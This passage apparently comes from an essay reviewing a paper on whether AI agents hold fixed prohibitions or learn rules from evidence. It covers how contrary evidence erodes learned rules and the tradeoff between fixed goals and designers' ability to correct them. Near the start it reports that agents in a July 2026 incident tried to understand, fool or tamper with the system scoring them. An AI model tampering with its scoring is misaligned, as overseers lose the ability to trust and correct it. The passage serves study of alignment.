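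Part of this result follows from the assumptions. Agents with a prohibition die out because the model leaves no copies of an agent that refuses a rewarded task, whereas a real assistant that wrongly withholds a document usually just annoys its user. Brennan and colleagues show that if refusing agents keep some of their copies, always refusing can be best even when humans occasionally reward the task. The model also assumes that agents see correctly what humans reward and cannot affect it, so the problem that Armstrong and colleagues describe cannot arise. Yet the draft opens with the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, in which, according to an independent investigation, OpenAI's agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that scored them. Brennan and colleagues ran experiments only on small neural networks and propose a test on a language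 model. Their formulas describe the trade-off precisely but don't show how strong a real system's prior should be.

### When a fixed goal is better

If an agent can revise its goal in response to evidence, bad evidence can corrupt that goal. Brennan and colleagues consider agents that have learned from humans to observe a rule and then enter a test environment that rewards only finished tasks. After 100 lessons in the rule, agents that started with b at 1 need 100 contrary encounters before they complete the task half the time. A monitored agent is more likely than not to break the rule within the first 12. With b at 10,000, these figures rise to about 10,100 and 119. Agents that give recent experience more weight can lose the rule much faster. If each encounter moves their estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest result, they complete the task at least half the time after 7 encounters,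 however long they had observed the rule. A prohibition survives any amount of such training. This favours a fixed goal when the designer trusts the original judgment more than the evidence the agent will later encounter, especially if the agent could produce that evidence itself.

The harm a single violation can do also matters, because only a prohibition rules violations out altogether. An evolved fear of snakes is useful because an animal without it might not survive the bite that would teach it to be afraid. Similarly, if one violation by any of 100 agents ends the whole deployment, agents with b at 10,000 have only a 25 per cent chance of getting through 139 encounters without one, even when the designer is right about the rule. A prior that gives 99.9 per cent to "never" raises that chance to 91 per cent, but with sixty such situations and an independent prior for each, it falls to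 about 0.25 per cent.

A designer who fixes a goal for these reasons should fix as little as possible. In the model, agents that refuse the task in every situation die out the first time humans reward it in any of them, so Brennan and colleagues recommend prohibitions only for particular situations where the right conduct is well established. The courier's bonus met neither condition for a fixed goal, because a trip through the market would have delayed the courier by two minutes and the designer's knowledge of the roads was the kind that goes out of date.

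A fixed goal protects against an agent that steers its own learning, but it also stops designers from correcting the goal later. If they can still correct it while the agent runs, they probably bring back some of the agent's influence over its learning that Armstrong and colleagues describe. In the model in *Alignment by Socialization*, the agent cannot ask for clarification or wait for a human decision, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that such options could change this tradeoff.

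They describe a compromise for when an agent that refuses a rewarded task keeps some of its copies. The agent estimates how often humans reward the task and always refuses while the estimate is below a threshold. It therefore acts as if the task were prohibited until enough evidence accumulates, then starts completing it. In a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, the number of encounters before its first violation grows in proportion to the length of its earlier training, whereas for the ordinary learner it grows only with the square root of that length.
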